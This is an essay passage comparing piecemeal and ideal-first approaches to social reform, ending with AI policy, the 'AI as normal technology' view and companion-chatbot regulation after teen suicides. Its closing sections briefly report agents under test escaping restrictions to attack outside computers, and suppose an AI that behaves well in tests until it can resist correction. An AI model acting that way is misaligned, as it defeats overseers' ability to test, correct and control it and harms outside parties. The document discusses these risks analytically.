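Some changes, like Schulman's example of the moon programme, cannot be divided into steps. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in September 1967, because all vehicles had to change sides together.

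Meeting a deadline can also matter more than average speed. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni wrote that "to try to muddle through a hurricane is folly", though he accepted that small steps might suit a democracy under most circumstances.

Governments may also fail to take the small steps. Atkinson (2011), in *Lindblom's lament*, agrees that incrementalism is not inherently conservative, but observes that Lindblom said little about governments that do nothing. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, compared simulated budgets with real ones. The real budgets fit a model in which governments pay too little attention to a problem for a long time and then too much. They do not fit a model in which governments only adjust last year's figures a little, which would make very large changes rare.

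This counts against incrementalism as a description of what governments do. Incrementalism could still be good advice, since a government that ignores a problem for years and then overreacts might have done better with small corrections along the way. But the speed argument depends on small steps coming regularly, and the budget evidence makes that look less likely.

### Where ideals come in

Lindblom also acknowledged a difficulty with his own method in 1979. People seem to need ideals that outlast the problem of the moment. He did not know how to reconcile this need with a method in which analysts mostly move away from ills, and he called the matter "unfinished business".

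His tentative answer was that ideals influence choices through trade-offs. Suppose legislators are choosing between two pension bills, one cheaper and one that leaves fewer widows poor. Those who care about equality will give more weight to the widows, and they can do so without describing an equal society.

That explains how an ideal can tip the choice between two bills, but not why anyone drafted them. Wilbur Cohen, who worked on Social Security from the 1930s to the 1960s, wanted much broader social insurance than any one Congress would pass, so he pressed for it one piece at a time. The laws of 1935 to 1965 were repairs, but Cohen also saw them as steps towards that broader system. Lindblom left some room for such aims. In the same article he recommended supplementing incremental analysis with speculative and sometimes utopian thinking about possible futures, though he did not say how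 much it should influence the next step.

### Dror, Etzioni and Goodin

The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror asked in the title of a 1964 article whether muddling through was "science or inertia". He thought Lindblom's advice was sound only if present policies work tolerably well and both the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Otherwise past steps are a poor guide to the next one, and officials get a respectable excuse for changing very little.

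Lindblom's speed argument partly answers the worry about inertia. People can often still learn about new means by trial and error on a small scale. Doctors' experience of running sanatoria was little guide to streptomycin, the first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis. In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council began a trial in which 55 patients received the drug and 52 had bed rest alone. After six months, 4 of the patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of those on bed rest alone. Many of the treated patients later got worse as their bacteria became resistant, and a second trial showed that adding another drug largely prevented resistance.

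Dror's condition about present policies is harder to answer. If they are very bad, a slightly better version may still be very bad.

Etzioni's main objection, in a 1967 article on mixed scanning, was that small steps have no direction unless someone has first made a fundamental decision. American defence spending jumped from about 5 to about 10 per cent of national output at the start of the Korean War and stayed near that level for years. The later adjustments were small, but they all followed from the decision to fight. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines mixed scanning as combining fundamental decisions with incremental ones that prepare for them or work out the details. In 1967 Etzioni had compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras, one for a rough view of the whole sky and one for close views of the areas that seem to need them.

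Lindblom could accept much of this, since he also wanted some wide-ranging thought. But people cannot always tell in advance which decisions will be fundamental. President Truman approved air and naval support for South Korea within days of the invasion in June 1950, and sent ground troops a few days after that. He had no time for a broad survey of the options, and the commitment grew by steps. Etzioni is right that some decisions shape many later ones, but the Korean case does not show that governments make those decisions by a broader kind of analysis.

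Goodin had already questioned, with Waldner, whether small changes are always safer. In a chapter on the errors of incrementalism in *Political Theory and Public Policy* (1982), he also doubted that they teach people as much as Lindblom supposed. He argued that people need a theory before they can learn from a trial, because otherwise they do not know which effects to look for or how long to wait for them. Some effects appear late, and others appear only when a change is large enough. A city that cuts bus fares by 5 per cent and sees no change in traffic has learned very little about what free buses would do.

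Lindblom claimed in 1959 that a succession of comparisons greatly reduces or even removes the need for theory, and Goodin's objection seems right against the stronger version. But someone planning a comprehensive reform needs even more theory and has fewer chances to find out that it is wrong. The University of Utah notes sensibly suggest building measures of success and review dates into a programme from the start, though reviewers still have to know roughly what they are looking for.

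In *Assessing incrementalism* (2011), Pal examines another assumption behind the method, that people can reverse a small step. They often can, but some small steps are hard to undo. In 1859 a landowner in the Australian colony of Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for hunting, and Australians are still trying to get rid of the rabbits' descendants.

### What has held up

The political scientist Jonathan Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, assesses Lindblom's attack on synoptic analysis separately from his argument for disjointed incrementalism. He finds that the attack has held up well, because there is now stronger evidence than in 1959 that individuals can think through only so much and that conflicting preferences shape policy.

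Disjointed incrementalism has done less well. Bendor counted more than 8,000 citations of the 1959 article but still called it "a spent intellectual force", because hardly anyone now discusses the method as a complete strategy. Some parts of the method are thriving, though, especially in computer science and operations research. People in those fields search for solutions close to the one they have, adapt them repeatedly, and put many minds to work on the same problem. They often combine these shortcuts with optimisation, which means picking the best available option and belongs more to the synoptic approach. The two are compatible, since someone can look at only five options and still pick the best of them.

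Shortcuts that work in computing may not work in government, where one department's solution can create problems for another. *A Model of Muddling Through* (Bendor, 1995) examined this with a formal model. Making repeated attempts at a problem and having several decision-makers work on it at once both help when policy areas do not conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. They may not help with other realistic kinds of conflict. For example, a housing department may keep finding cheaper land further from the city centre while the transport department keeps trying to shorten journeys. Each learns from its own trials but undoes some of the other's progress.

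Lindblom's best-known claim, that it is better to search by small steps, held up even less well. Bendor found that it fails in many plausible settings. For example, people who consider only small changes can get stuck at a local optimum, an arrangement that is better than any other one small step away but worse than another further off.

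## The case for settling the ideal first

When every small change would make things worse, reformers have reached a local optimum. They cannot tell from that alone whether a better arrangement exists further away. People who want to settle the ideal first think reformers need a picture of a much better society to find out, though most who hold this view do not want to demolish the present society to get there.

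### Neurath and Mannheim

Otto Neurath (1882–1945) planned a socialist economy before he had any power to create one. He presented his plan to the workers' council in Munich in January 1919. In March a socialist government in Bavaria appointed him to bring the economy under public control, and he stayed on when revolutionary councils took over in April. Troops ended council rule within weeks, and a court convicted him of assisting high treason. Neurath thought the socialist movement had too few plans like his, and he partly blamed Marxism. He wrote soon afterwards that by killing off "playful utopianism", Marxists had kept their party united and scientific but had also paralysed people's resolve to think up new forms of society.

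Neurath wanted social scientists to supply the missing designs. He proposed calling any social order that exists only in thought a "utopia", whether or not it is possible. In a 1919 text quoted in *Otto Neurath's Scientific Utopianism Revisited* (Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha, 2023), he set such utopias "alongside the constructions of engineers". Just as an engineer may draw several bridges before anyone builds one, social scientists would work out groups of utopias and show how they differ. He called this study comparative utopistics.

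Drawing up a design also makes people ask what else would have to change. Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha give the example of a new public health centre, which may do little good unless the town also adjusts its sanitation, public transport and electricity supply. They argue that Neurath's method suits piecemeal engineering as well as plans for whole economies.

Popper's arguments mostly don't apply to this use of utopias. Comparing six designs on paper hurts nobody and doesn't commit anyone to one ideal for generations. Neurath insisted that people have to decide between the designs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath*, he thought it unavoidable to judge plans by several criteria at once, so no expert could pick the best plan by calculating a single score.

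Neurath believed that some imagined societies support conclusions about real ones, but, as Linsbichler and Ferreira da Cunha point out, he never specified which. Popper's argument about missing knowledge applies to this method, and much more strongly to Neurath's work in Munich, where he was planning to socialise a whole economy.

Karl Mannheim (1893–1947), a Hungarian-born sociologist, moved to London after losing his chair at Frankfurt when the Nazis took power. In *Man and Society in an Age of Reconstruction* (1940), he argued that modern societies had become too interdependent to run without planning. He compared them to a railway, where one accident disrupts far more traffic than a stagecoach accident did. The bank failures of 1931 fit the comparison. Austria's largest bank got into difficulties in May, the panic spread to Germany by July, and Britain left the gold standard in September.

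If institutions depend on one another this closely, a government that repairs them one at a time may keep causing new trouble elsewhere. Mannheim concluded that the government should coordinate them from a few key positions, under parliamentary control. He called this "planning for freedom" and contrasted it with dictatorship.

Neither Mannheim nor Neurath thought that planners could start from nothing. Mannheim compared reconstructing a society to changing the wheels of a moving train, and Neurath similarly compared knowledge to a ship that its sailors must rebuild on the open sea. Popper had a good reply to Mannheim in *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that nobody can control all the relations in a society, because every new control creates further relations that would need controlling too. This is a stronger objection to steering a whole society than to coordinating a few things,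 such as credit and employment. Interdependence is also a weak argument for central planning, since a planner's mistakes would spread through the same connections as a bank's.

### A good step that blocks a better one

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) later argued for an ideal without relying on central planning. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) divides the study of justice into ideal theory, which describes the principles of a perfectly just society, and nonideal theory, which deals with the injustices of actual ones. Rawls thought ideal theory had to come first because without it nonideal theory has no aim.

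Rawls assumed that almost everyone in the ideal society follows the rules. *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (Hendrix 2010) explains the purpose of this assumption. If a philosopher compares two sets of principles and people break the first set more often than the second, the philosopher can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the principles and how much from the rule-breaking. Popper wanted reformers to change one institution at a time for much the same reason. Rawls also allowed for human limits by excluding principles that ordinary people could not live by.

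Simmons (2010), in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, worked out what this implies for reform. On his reading of Rawls, a policy must be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work, and reformers should deal with worse injustices before lesser ones. Popper might have agreed with that much, but by "likely to work" Simmons means likely to work as part of a strategy for ending all injustice. Hendrix quotes him describing this target as "an integrated, rather than piecemeal, goal". A policy that relieves an injustice today can therefore fail the test if it hinders greater justice later. Reformers may sometimes have to choose a policy that is worse for now because the better one would permanently block progress toward ending all injustice.

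Suppose 60 out of every 100 workers in a country get no pay when they are sick, and parliament can pass one of two bills. The first makes large firms pay full wages to sick employees, which covers 45 of the 60. The second sets up a public scheme that covers all 60 but pays only a third of their wages. If everyone earns the same and is equally likely to fall ill, the first bill replaces three-quarters of the income these 60 workers lose to sickness, and the second replaces a third.

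A reformer who looked only at present hardship would choose the first bill. But that bill leaves out 15 workers, mostly casual labourers and employees of small firms. The other 85 now have sick pay and see no reason to pay taxes for a public scheme, so parliament never creates one. Under the second bill, all 60 workers want higher payments, and after ten years they persuade parliament to raise the rate to full wages. From then on the public scheme replaces 60 units a year.

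Even so, the second bill's cumulative total would not catch up until the twenty-seventh year. Most of the harm from waiting would fall on people who became ill in the first decade, and they are the people Popper thought reformers owed the most. The case for the second bill also depends on a forecast of how people will vote ten years later.

The example shows that reformers have to look ahead, but not that they need a theory of perfect justice, since anyone could arrive at the goal "no sick worker should go without pay" by starting from the evil. Simmons needs a further argument, and the best candidate is that reforms in different fields interfere with one another. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, gives the example of generous welfare and open borders. Some people think each would make a country more just but the two would fail together, because the welfare system could not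 cope with the number of arrivals. Others think the two could work together, but opening the borders first would destroy support for welfare. Someone who considers each problem separately will miss both difficulties.

Barrett still doubts that the ideal should be the target. The interactions that make a comprehensive goal attractive also make it very hard to know what that goal should include. Three followers of Rawls could accept the same principles, but one might expect a free market to realise them, another a welfare state and the third socialism. They would then disagree about whether nationalising health care was a step forward.

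Hendrix adds that reformers with a clear goal may still not know what stands in the way. If the main obstacle is inherited custom, as John Stuart Mill thought, then argument may shift it. If it is the organisation of the economy, as Marx thought, argument will achieve little until that changes. Hendrix also takes seriously Michel Foucault's view that institutions shape what people count as knowledge, which would give theorists a reason to distrust their own ideals. He concludes that the ideal may come first logically, but that in practice it may be best to start with injustices we already know how to fight, a practical recommendation close to Popper's.

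### Whether climbers need to know the highest mountain

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected Rawls's approach of settling the ideal first altogether. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he criticised a tradition he called transcendental institutionalism, which looks for perfectly just institutions. According to Hinsch (2011), Sen traced it from Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant to Rawls, and was impatient with ideals that give no practical help against obvious injustice.

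Sen's best-known argument compares justice to the height of mountains. Nobody needs to know that Everest is the highest mountain to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley. Surveyors can measure both, at about 5,900 and 6,200 metres. In the same way, people could see that abolishing slavery would make the world less unjust without agreeing on what a perfectly just world would be like.

Sen added that even people who know the ideal may learn little from it about the alternatives. Someone who likes red wine best and white wine second may dislike a mixture of the two, even though the mixture resembles red wine more than white wine does. Similarly, a society that copies half of an ideal society's features may be worse than one that copies none.

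Simmons replied that the relative height of two lower peaks settles which one to climb only if both lie on equally good paths to the highest peak. A party that wants to climb Everest would be foolish to go up the nearest hill just because it is higher than the camp. The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* describes the worry that a society following the rule "just go up" could be stranded on a minor summit.

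Both are partly right, because they are answering different questions. Barrett distinguishes using an ideal as a benchmark, for judging which of two societies is more just, from using it as a target for long-term reform. Sen's argument against needing a benchmark is very strong, but it does not show that reformers can do without a target. In the sick-pay example, they could measure both bills correctly and still choose the one that led to no further progress.

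But Simmons's reply is weak too, because climbers know where Everest is and have agreed to go there, while reformers may not know what the ideal is or agree on it. In *More On Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (Crooked Timber, 2016), John Holbo complains that Rawls neither explored the highest peak nor drew a route to it from where we are. If he is right, even reformers who accept that they need a route cannot get one from Rawls.

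### Gaus on distance and ignorance

Gerald Gaus (1952–2020), an American political philosopher, thought that nobody could draw a reliable map of possible societies. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he argued that we can predict fairly well how societies similar to ours would work, but that our predictions get worse as societies get less familiar. The ideal society is probably very unfamiliar, so our predictions are least reliable for the society reformers most want to know about.

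Gaus (2018), answering his critics, built a small example on a model by the social scientist Scott Page. A society has to supply public goods, supply private goods, distribute incomes and allocate jobs. It can leave each of these to the market, to a bureaucracy or to a democratic vote, which makes 3^4, or 81, possible societies. With ten such tasks there would be 59,049. Gaus imagined a market socialist who judges four of the 81 as follows, on a scale where the ideal scores 100:

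| | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Present society** | Bureaucracy | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| **Step towards the ideal** | Vote | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| **Step away from the ideal** | Bureaucracy | Market | Bureaucracy | Market | 60 |
| **Ideal** | Vote | Market | Vote | Vote | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote makes the society more like the ideal. But while the market still sets incomes, rich people may dominate the voting, so the justice score falls to 40. Letting officials set incomes raises the score to 60 by spreading money more fairly, but gives experts a power that the ideal reserves for citizens. Reformers must choose between making society more just now and moving it closer to the ideal. Gaus called this "The Choice" and argued that it becomes almost certain to arise as institutions multiply and affect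 one another more.

The next step towards the ideal might be a society that votes on public goods while officials set incomes. Gaus did not score this society because he did not think anyone could say how it would work. He then asked how the socialist could be so sure of the ideal, which is even further away. People who got halfway to the ideal would almost certainly revise their view of it, and might even find that they had already passed it.

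Doubt about how good the ideal is can change whether it is worth pursuing. Suppose the society can either stay at 60 for good or drop to 40 and try for an ideal worth 100, and that if the attempt fails it stays at 40. Ignoring the time spent on the way, the attempt is worth making if the chance of success is better than one in three. If the ideal turns out to be worth only 70, the chance has to be better than two in three, and few reformers could claim to know their odds precisely enough to distinguish the two.

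Gaus's argument improves on Popper's argument about knowledge. Popper said that we have too little experience of rebuilding societies, and one could answer that we should get some. Gaus explains why even plenty of experience with familiar institutions is a poor guide to unfamiliar ones, since an institution that works well now may work badly once the institutions around it change.

But how much an ideal differs from our own society only roughly indicates how little we know about it. A country with no public health insurance can study dozens that have it, even if adopting it would be a large change. Gaus's argument is strongest against ideals that nobody has tried, such as an economy that allocates all jobs by vote.

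Distance from the ideal also depends on the values of the person measuring it. If we count the tasks that a society organises differently from the ideal, the present society and the bureaucratic one are equally far away, with three mismatches each. Gaus put the bureaucratic one further away because rule by experts conflicts with self-government. Someone with different values would order the 81 societies differently. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) describes the resulting dilemma. People in a like-minded society can see only a few alternatives, while people in a diverse one see more but disagree about what to look for. Gaus preferred the diverse society, which he called the open society, using Popper's term.

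### Utopias without fixed blueprints

Some defenders of utopia accept most of this and still think Popper gave up too much. The British sociologist Ruth Levitas, in *Utopia as Method* (2013), treats utopia as a way of thinking about society, with results that always remain provisional. H. G. Wells had told sociologists in 1906 that creating utopias and criticising them thoroughly was the proper method of their subject, and Levitas takes him at his word. (Neurath belongs in the same company, and *Otto Neurath's Modernist Utopianism* (2024) links him with Wells too.)

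Levitas divides the method into archaeology, ontology and architecture. Suppose a party promises that talent and effort alone will decide who gets ahead. Archaeology means uncovering the idea of a good society implicit in the promise, which here is a society that still has badly paid jobs somebody must do. Ontology means asking what kind of people would flourish there, and how those who lost the competition would come to see themselves. Architecture means designing alternative institutions in enough detail for people to argue about them.

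Popper's warning about ideals that rulers must protect from criticism does not apply to Levitas's method, because its purpose is criticism. Popper's argument about knowledge applies only to the architecture, and only if someone treats the design as a forecast. The archaeology raises a problem for Popper's own side, since a piecemeal reformer's programme may also take for granted a good society that nobody has examined.

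The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (1947–2019) preferred to look for pieces of a better society that people had already built, which he called real utopias. In *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), he asked whether a proposed alternative was desirable, whether it would work and keep working, and whether it could be reached from existing conditions. One of his main examples was participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil. From 1989, residents met in neighbourhood assemblies to set priorities for the city's investment, and poorer districts got more of the money for things like sewers and paved roads.

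Popper would have had little reason to object to the assemblies, because the city changed only one institution, people could see whether the sewers arrived, and other cities could copy the idea or not. Unlike Popper, Wright wanted such experiments to add up to an alternative to capitalism. He spoke of a compass instead of a map because he thought socialists could know which direction they wanted to go without knowing what they would find there.

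Wright also considered a sudden break with capitalism and was sceptical of it for reasons similar to Popper's. Even if socialism eventually made most people better off, investment would probably collapse during the transition and living standards would fall. A government that kept holding free elections might lose one before things improved. Simmons's argument has the same problem, since the people who live through the worse step can vote on whether to continue.

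Popper's arguments have more force against the Brazilian philosopher and politician Roberto Mangabeira Unger. In *False Necessity* (1987) Unger argued that ordinary reforms keep failing because they don't change the framework, meaning the basic institutions and assumptions that determine what people normally fight over and who usually wins. For example, a left-wing government raises wages, businesses stop investing, groups of workers quarrel over what is left, and the government retreats. Unger wanted reforms that would change the framework, though piece by piece. His proposals included a public fund that would lend capital to teams of workers for a time and then lend it to others, and a legal right to break up entrenched concentrations of power.

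Changes like these would affect much of the economy at once, and it would be hard to tell which change had caused which effect. Popper makes this objection to complex reforms, and Unger doesn't fully answer it. But Unger's ideal is a society that people can easily revise, a "structure-revising structure", so nobody has to protect it from second thoughts. Leão (2015), in *Into the Practical Application of Piecemeal Social Engineering*, finds a similar ideal in Popper himself, a tradition of liberty within which people can follow their own blueprints. William MacAskill's viatopia, a proposal for the transition to advanced AI, likewise aims at a state from which people could still choose among many futures.

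Popper and Unger disagreed about how easy it should be to change basic institutions. Unger thought that constitutions with many checks protect those who already hold power, so he wanted governments to be able to break deadlocks quickly and try large programmes. Popper cared most about being able to remove bad rulers without bloodshed. A government that can rewrite basic institutions in a single term can correct its predecessor's mistakes, but it can also make itself harder to remove.

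## AI strategy by repairing observed harms

Nobody has lived in a society with superintelligence, so anyone designing such a society faces Gaus's problem of unfamiliar societies in an extreme form. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI policy can do without such a design. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare the present with the start of the Industrial Revolution. People then could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, they argue, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but people still control it, and say they do not know what comes afterwards. If that world arrives, they expect people to be better placed to prepare for the next one.

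*AI as Normal Technology* puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant, nor does it mean that AI's effects are easy to foresee. The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), discusses a scenario for the years to 2026 that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. Many people predicted that AI would soon be manipulating elections, which had not happened by 2025, and most observers did not expect AI companions. If forecasters do this badly five years ahead, there is very little basis for designing a society for after superintelligence.

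Correcting mistakes also takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough to allow it. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, and spreading those products through society, which is called diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, illustrates these stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and law firms adopting the tool. Most benefits and harms come with diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rearranged them around production lines. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

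Regulators can respond to particular failures. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, and they didn't need a view of what the financial system should finally look like to do so.

### Policy without risk probabilities

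Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe estimate its probability, multiply by how bad it would be, and compare the result with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a licensing rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. If that risk is 1 in 100, the rule prevents $500 billion of expected damage a year, or fifty times its cost. If it is 1 in 100,000, the rule prevents $500 million, a twentieth of its cost.

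Narayanan and Kapoor point out that estimates of AI risk often differ by this much. An insurer can price car accidents from the record of past ones, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar events to count and no precise model, so they are reporting personal judgements. They may not even know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. (The two authors think that limiting who can have powerful AI might raise it.)

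Another objection is political, since Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore prefer policies that people with different values can accept, and that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

I find the criticism of the numbers convincing, but a government can't avoid judging the risk by refusing to put a number on it. If it declines to license AI developers, it is acting as though the danger is small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their forecast as the median outcome, so someone could agree with it and still want to guard against something much worse.

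Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that governments should learn more about the risk before adopting the most restrictive precautions. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against the intentions of its developer or user, is a similar kind of risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

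So they want to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Governments would fund research into questions such as how criminals and terrorists actually use AI, about which surprisingly little is known, and would monitor AI's use and failures. The existing AI Incident Database depends on news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't notice. Officials would tell researchers what evidence they could act on and judge every AI policy partly by what people could learn from it. For example, publishing a model's weights, the numbers a developer sets by training it, lets outsiders study its risks, but a model that stays on the company's servers may be easier to monitor in use.

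Popper would have liked this approach because it treats policy as a way of finding errors. But AI companies keep changing their models, unlike an asteroid, which stays the same while astronomers measure it. A reassuring result about this year's model may therefore not hold for next year's.

### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor's general strategy is to build resilience, a society's capacity to limit damage and recover when harm occurs. They take the idea from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compared it with three other ways to govern a new technology: analysing risks in advance, taking precautions, and making people liable for harm. The essay sorts resilience measures into four groups.

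| Purpose | Examples | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect the foundations of democracy** | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| **Build the capacity for defence and policymaking** | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still useful |
| **Set up warnings and defences** | Early warning systems, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers, help for software developers to find flaws with AI | Still useful |
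| **Spread AI and authority over it** | Open release of models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make AI harder to control |

The essay recommends pursuing the last group too, though cautiously, with governments ready to change course if AI develops differently. This plan is weak because, although a government can merge its regulators again, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lindblom's method depended on reversing mistaken steps, and if releasing a model proves to be a mistake, it will be one of the hardest to reverse.

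Most of the other measures have to be in place before anyone gets hurt. A hospital can report an AI tool's errors only if a reporting system exists, and a whistleblower needs legal protection before speaking out. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to identify ethical problems early, while developers can still change how they deploy a technology. Their proposals therefore go well beyond repairing harm after it happens. They don't require an ideal society to aim at, but they do require some view of what is worth protecting. Marchant and Stevens define resilience partly as preserving a system's core values and functions, but people who think the present system is unjust may not want to preserve all of its functions.

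### Slow diffusion and the progress of 2026

AI models improved quickly in 2026, especially at tasks where a computer can check the answer. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework would hold unless a discontinuity made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. The obvious candidate was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but did not expect it to transform the economy by itself. An AI system might design a drug in a day, but doctors would still have to test it, often on thousands of people over ten to fifteen years.

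Narayanan also presented measurements showing that, over about two years, leading AI agents became much more accurate on tests but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The difference between accuracy and reliability matters to anyone who wants to use an agent unsupervised. Benchmarks usually give the same score of 70 per cent to two very different agents. One succeeds every time on the same 70 tasks out of 100, so a company can safely give it those 70. The other fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on any task, which makes it useless for most automation.

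The main answer to faster progress, then, is that society changes more slowly than the models do. That answer works well for harms that reach people through products, but it worked less well that summer, when AI agents under test got around their restrictions and attacked other organisations' computers. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking.

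I think the first concession is the most serious. A year earlier, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* had said that risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and that people therefore need not worry as much about the speed of development. But slow diffusion does not protect against an agent that escapes from a test, because the agent can do harm without anyone adopting it.

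Kapoor and Narayanan still want to identify specific risks and deal with each, and they now name cyberattacks as an urgent one, along with biological risks and military AI. They want companies to be legally liable for what their AI agents do, and they want more investment in AI control, meaning techniques that keep an AI system from doing damage even if its aims are wrong.

By November they were writing that they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Its founders believe that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They called resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risks and said it must become central. They also want serious institutional reforms and ask, for example, whether drug testing could become faster so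 that patients benefit sooner from AI's discoveries.

Their two aims could conflict. If STABL removes obstacles to the use of AI, people will have less time to notice and correct harms. Its founders could try to remove the obstacles that only waste time and keep those that protect people, but the same procedure often does both.

### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots, one of the surprises the *Guide* mentions, are a fairly complete test of the repair strategy. These programs play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The Californian company Character.AI opened its service to the public in 2022. In a survey the advocacy group Common Sense Media published in July 2025, 72 per cent of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once.

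Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old Character.AI user in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had spent months in intimate conversation with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. At about the same time, Character.AI announced safety changes, including a message that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It later added a separate model for teenagers and activity reports for parents.

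More families sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed long conversations with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot rather than a companion app. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and it must take measures against sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. New York already had a similar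 but narrower law in force. The governor vetoed a stricter bill the same day he signed SB 243, saying it might in effect stop minors from using chatbots altogether.

Character.AI then went further than SB 243 required. In late October it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November 2025. The deadline fell two years after Peralta's death and 21 months after Setzer's. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided how far the chatbots had caused these deaths.

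According to the 2025 essay, such questions are hard partly because some products' harms are harder to trace than others. When a car or an aircraft crashes, investigators can often trace the cause to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm it does, and regulators have been slow to act. Companion chatbots fall somewhere in between. Their operators have a written record of every conversation, which is far more than most investigators of a suicide have, but no one can tell from the record what a teenager would have done without the chatbot.

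One of the best-known services stopped offering minors the kind of conversation that had worried their parents, and operators in two large states now have legal duties towards users in crisis. But minors can lie about their age or use another app, and SB 243's special protections for them apply only when the operator knows they are minors. Adults can become just as attached to a chatbot. It is also hard to say whether these repairs have prevented any deaths. California's operators do not have to start reporting to the state's suicide prevention office until July 2027, and their reports will count referrals to crisis services rather than deaths prevented.

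This history fits Lindblom's serial policy-making. Parents, judges, legislators and the company each corrected part of the problem without having to agree on what place AI should have in childhood. But the assumption of slow diffusion fits poorly here. The essay said in 2025 that there had been no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Teenagers could start chatting with a fictional character without asking a school, an employer or a regulator. Few people would have called that a consequential task, but it became one when a teenager mentioned suicide.

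### Quicker repairs to software

Programmers can repair some technical faults quickly. When someone finds a security flaw in a widely used program, its developers can often write a fix within days and test whether it works, although users still have to install it.

In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders should have powerful AI because they can use it to find flaws before attackers do. They cite Google, which found potential security problems more effectively after adding language models to its tools for testing open-source software. A company cannot use a similar test to establish that its chatbot has become safe for a lonely 14-year-old.

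### Harms that stay hidden or cannot be undone

With companion chatbots, as with most software flaws, people could see that something had gone wrong, and enough of society remained unharmed to respond. Critics of the repair strategy argue that advanced AI may cause harms that meet neither condition. An AI system might behave well in every test until it had enough power to resist correction, and people who then noticed a first harm might be unable to prevent further ones.

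People may also not know which harms to look for. Commenting on a run of discoveries in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI #197* that AI will gain capabilities in ways people were not considering in advance, and that anyone who says AI will do only a given list of things is reasoning from a bad premise. The comment was not aimed at Kapoor and Narayanan, but it bears on their advice to identify specific risks and address each one, because nobody can build a specific defence against a risk they have not identified.

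Part of their reply is that resilience does not depend entirely on a list of dangers. A free press, expert officials and secure computer systems help against many dangers, including some nobody has thought of. The 2025 essay also argues that organisations will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved itself on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

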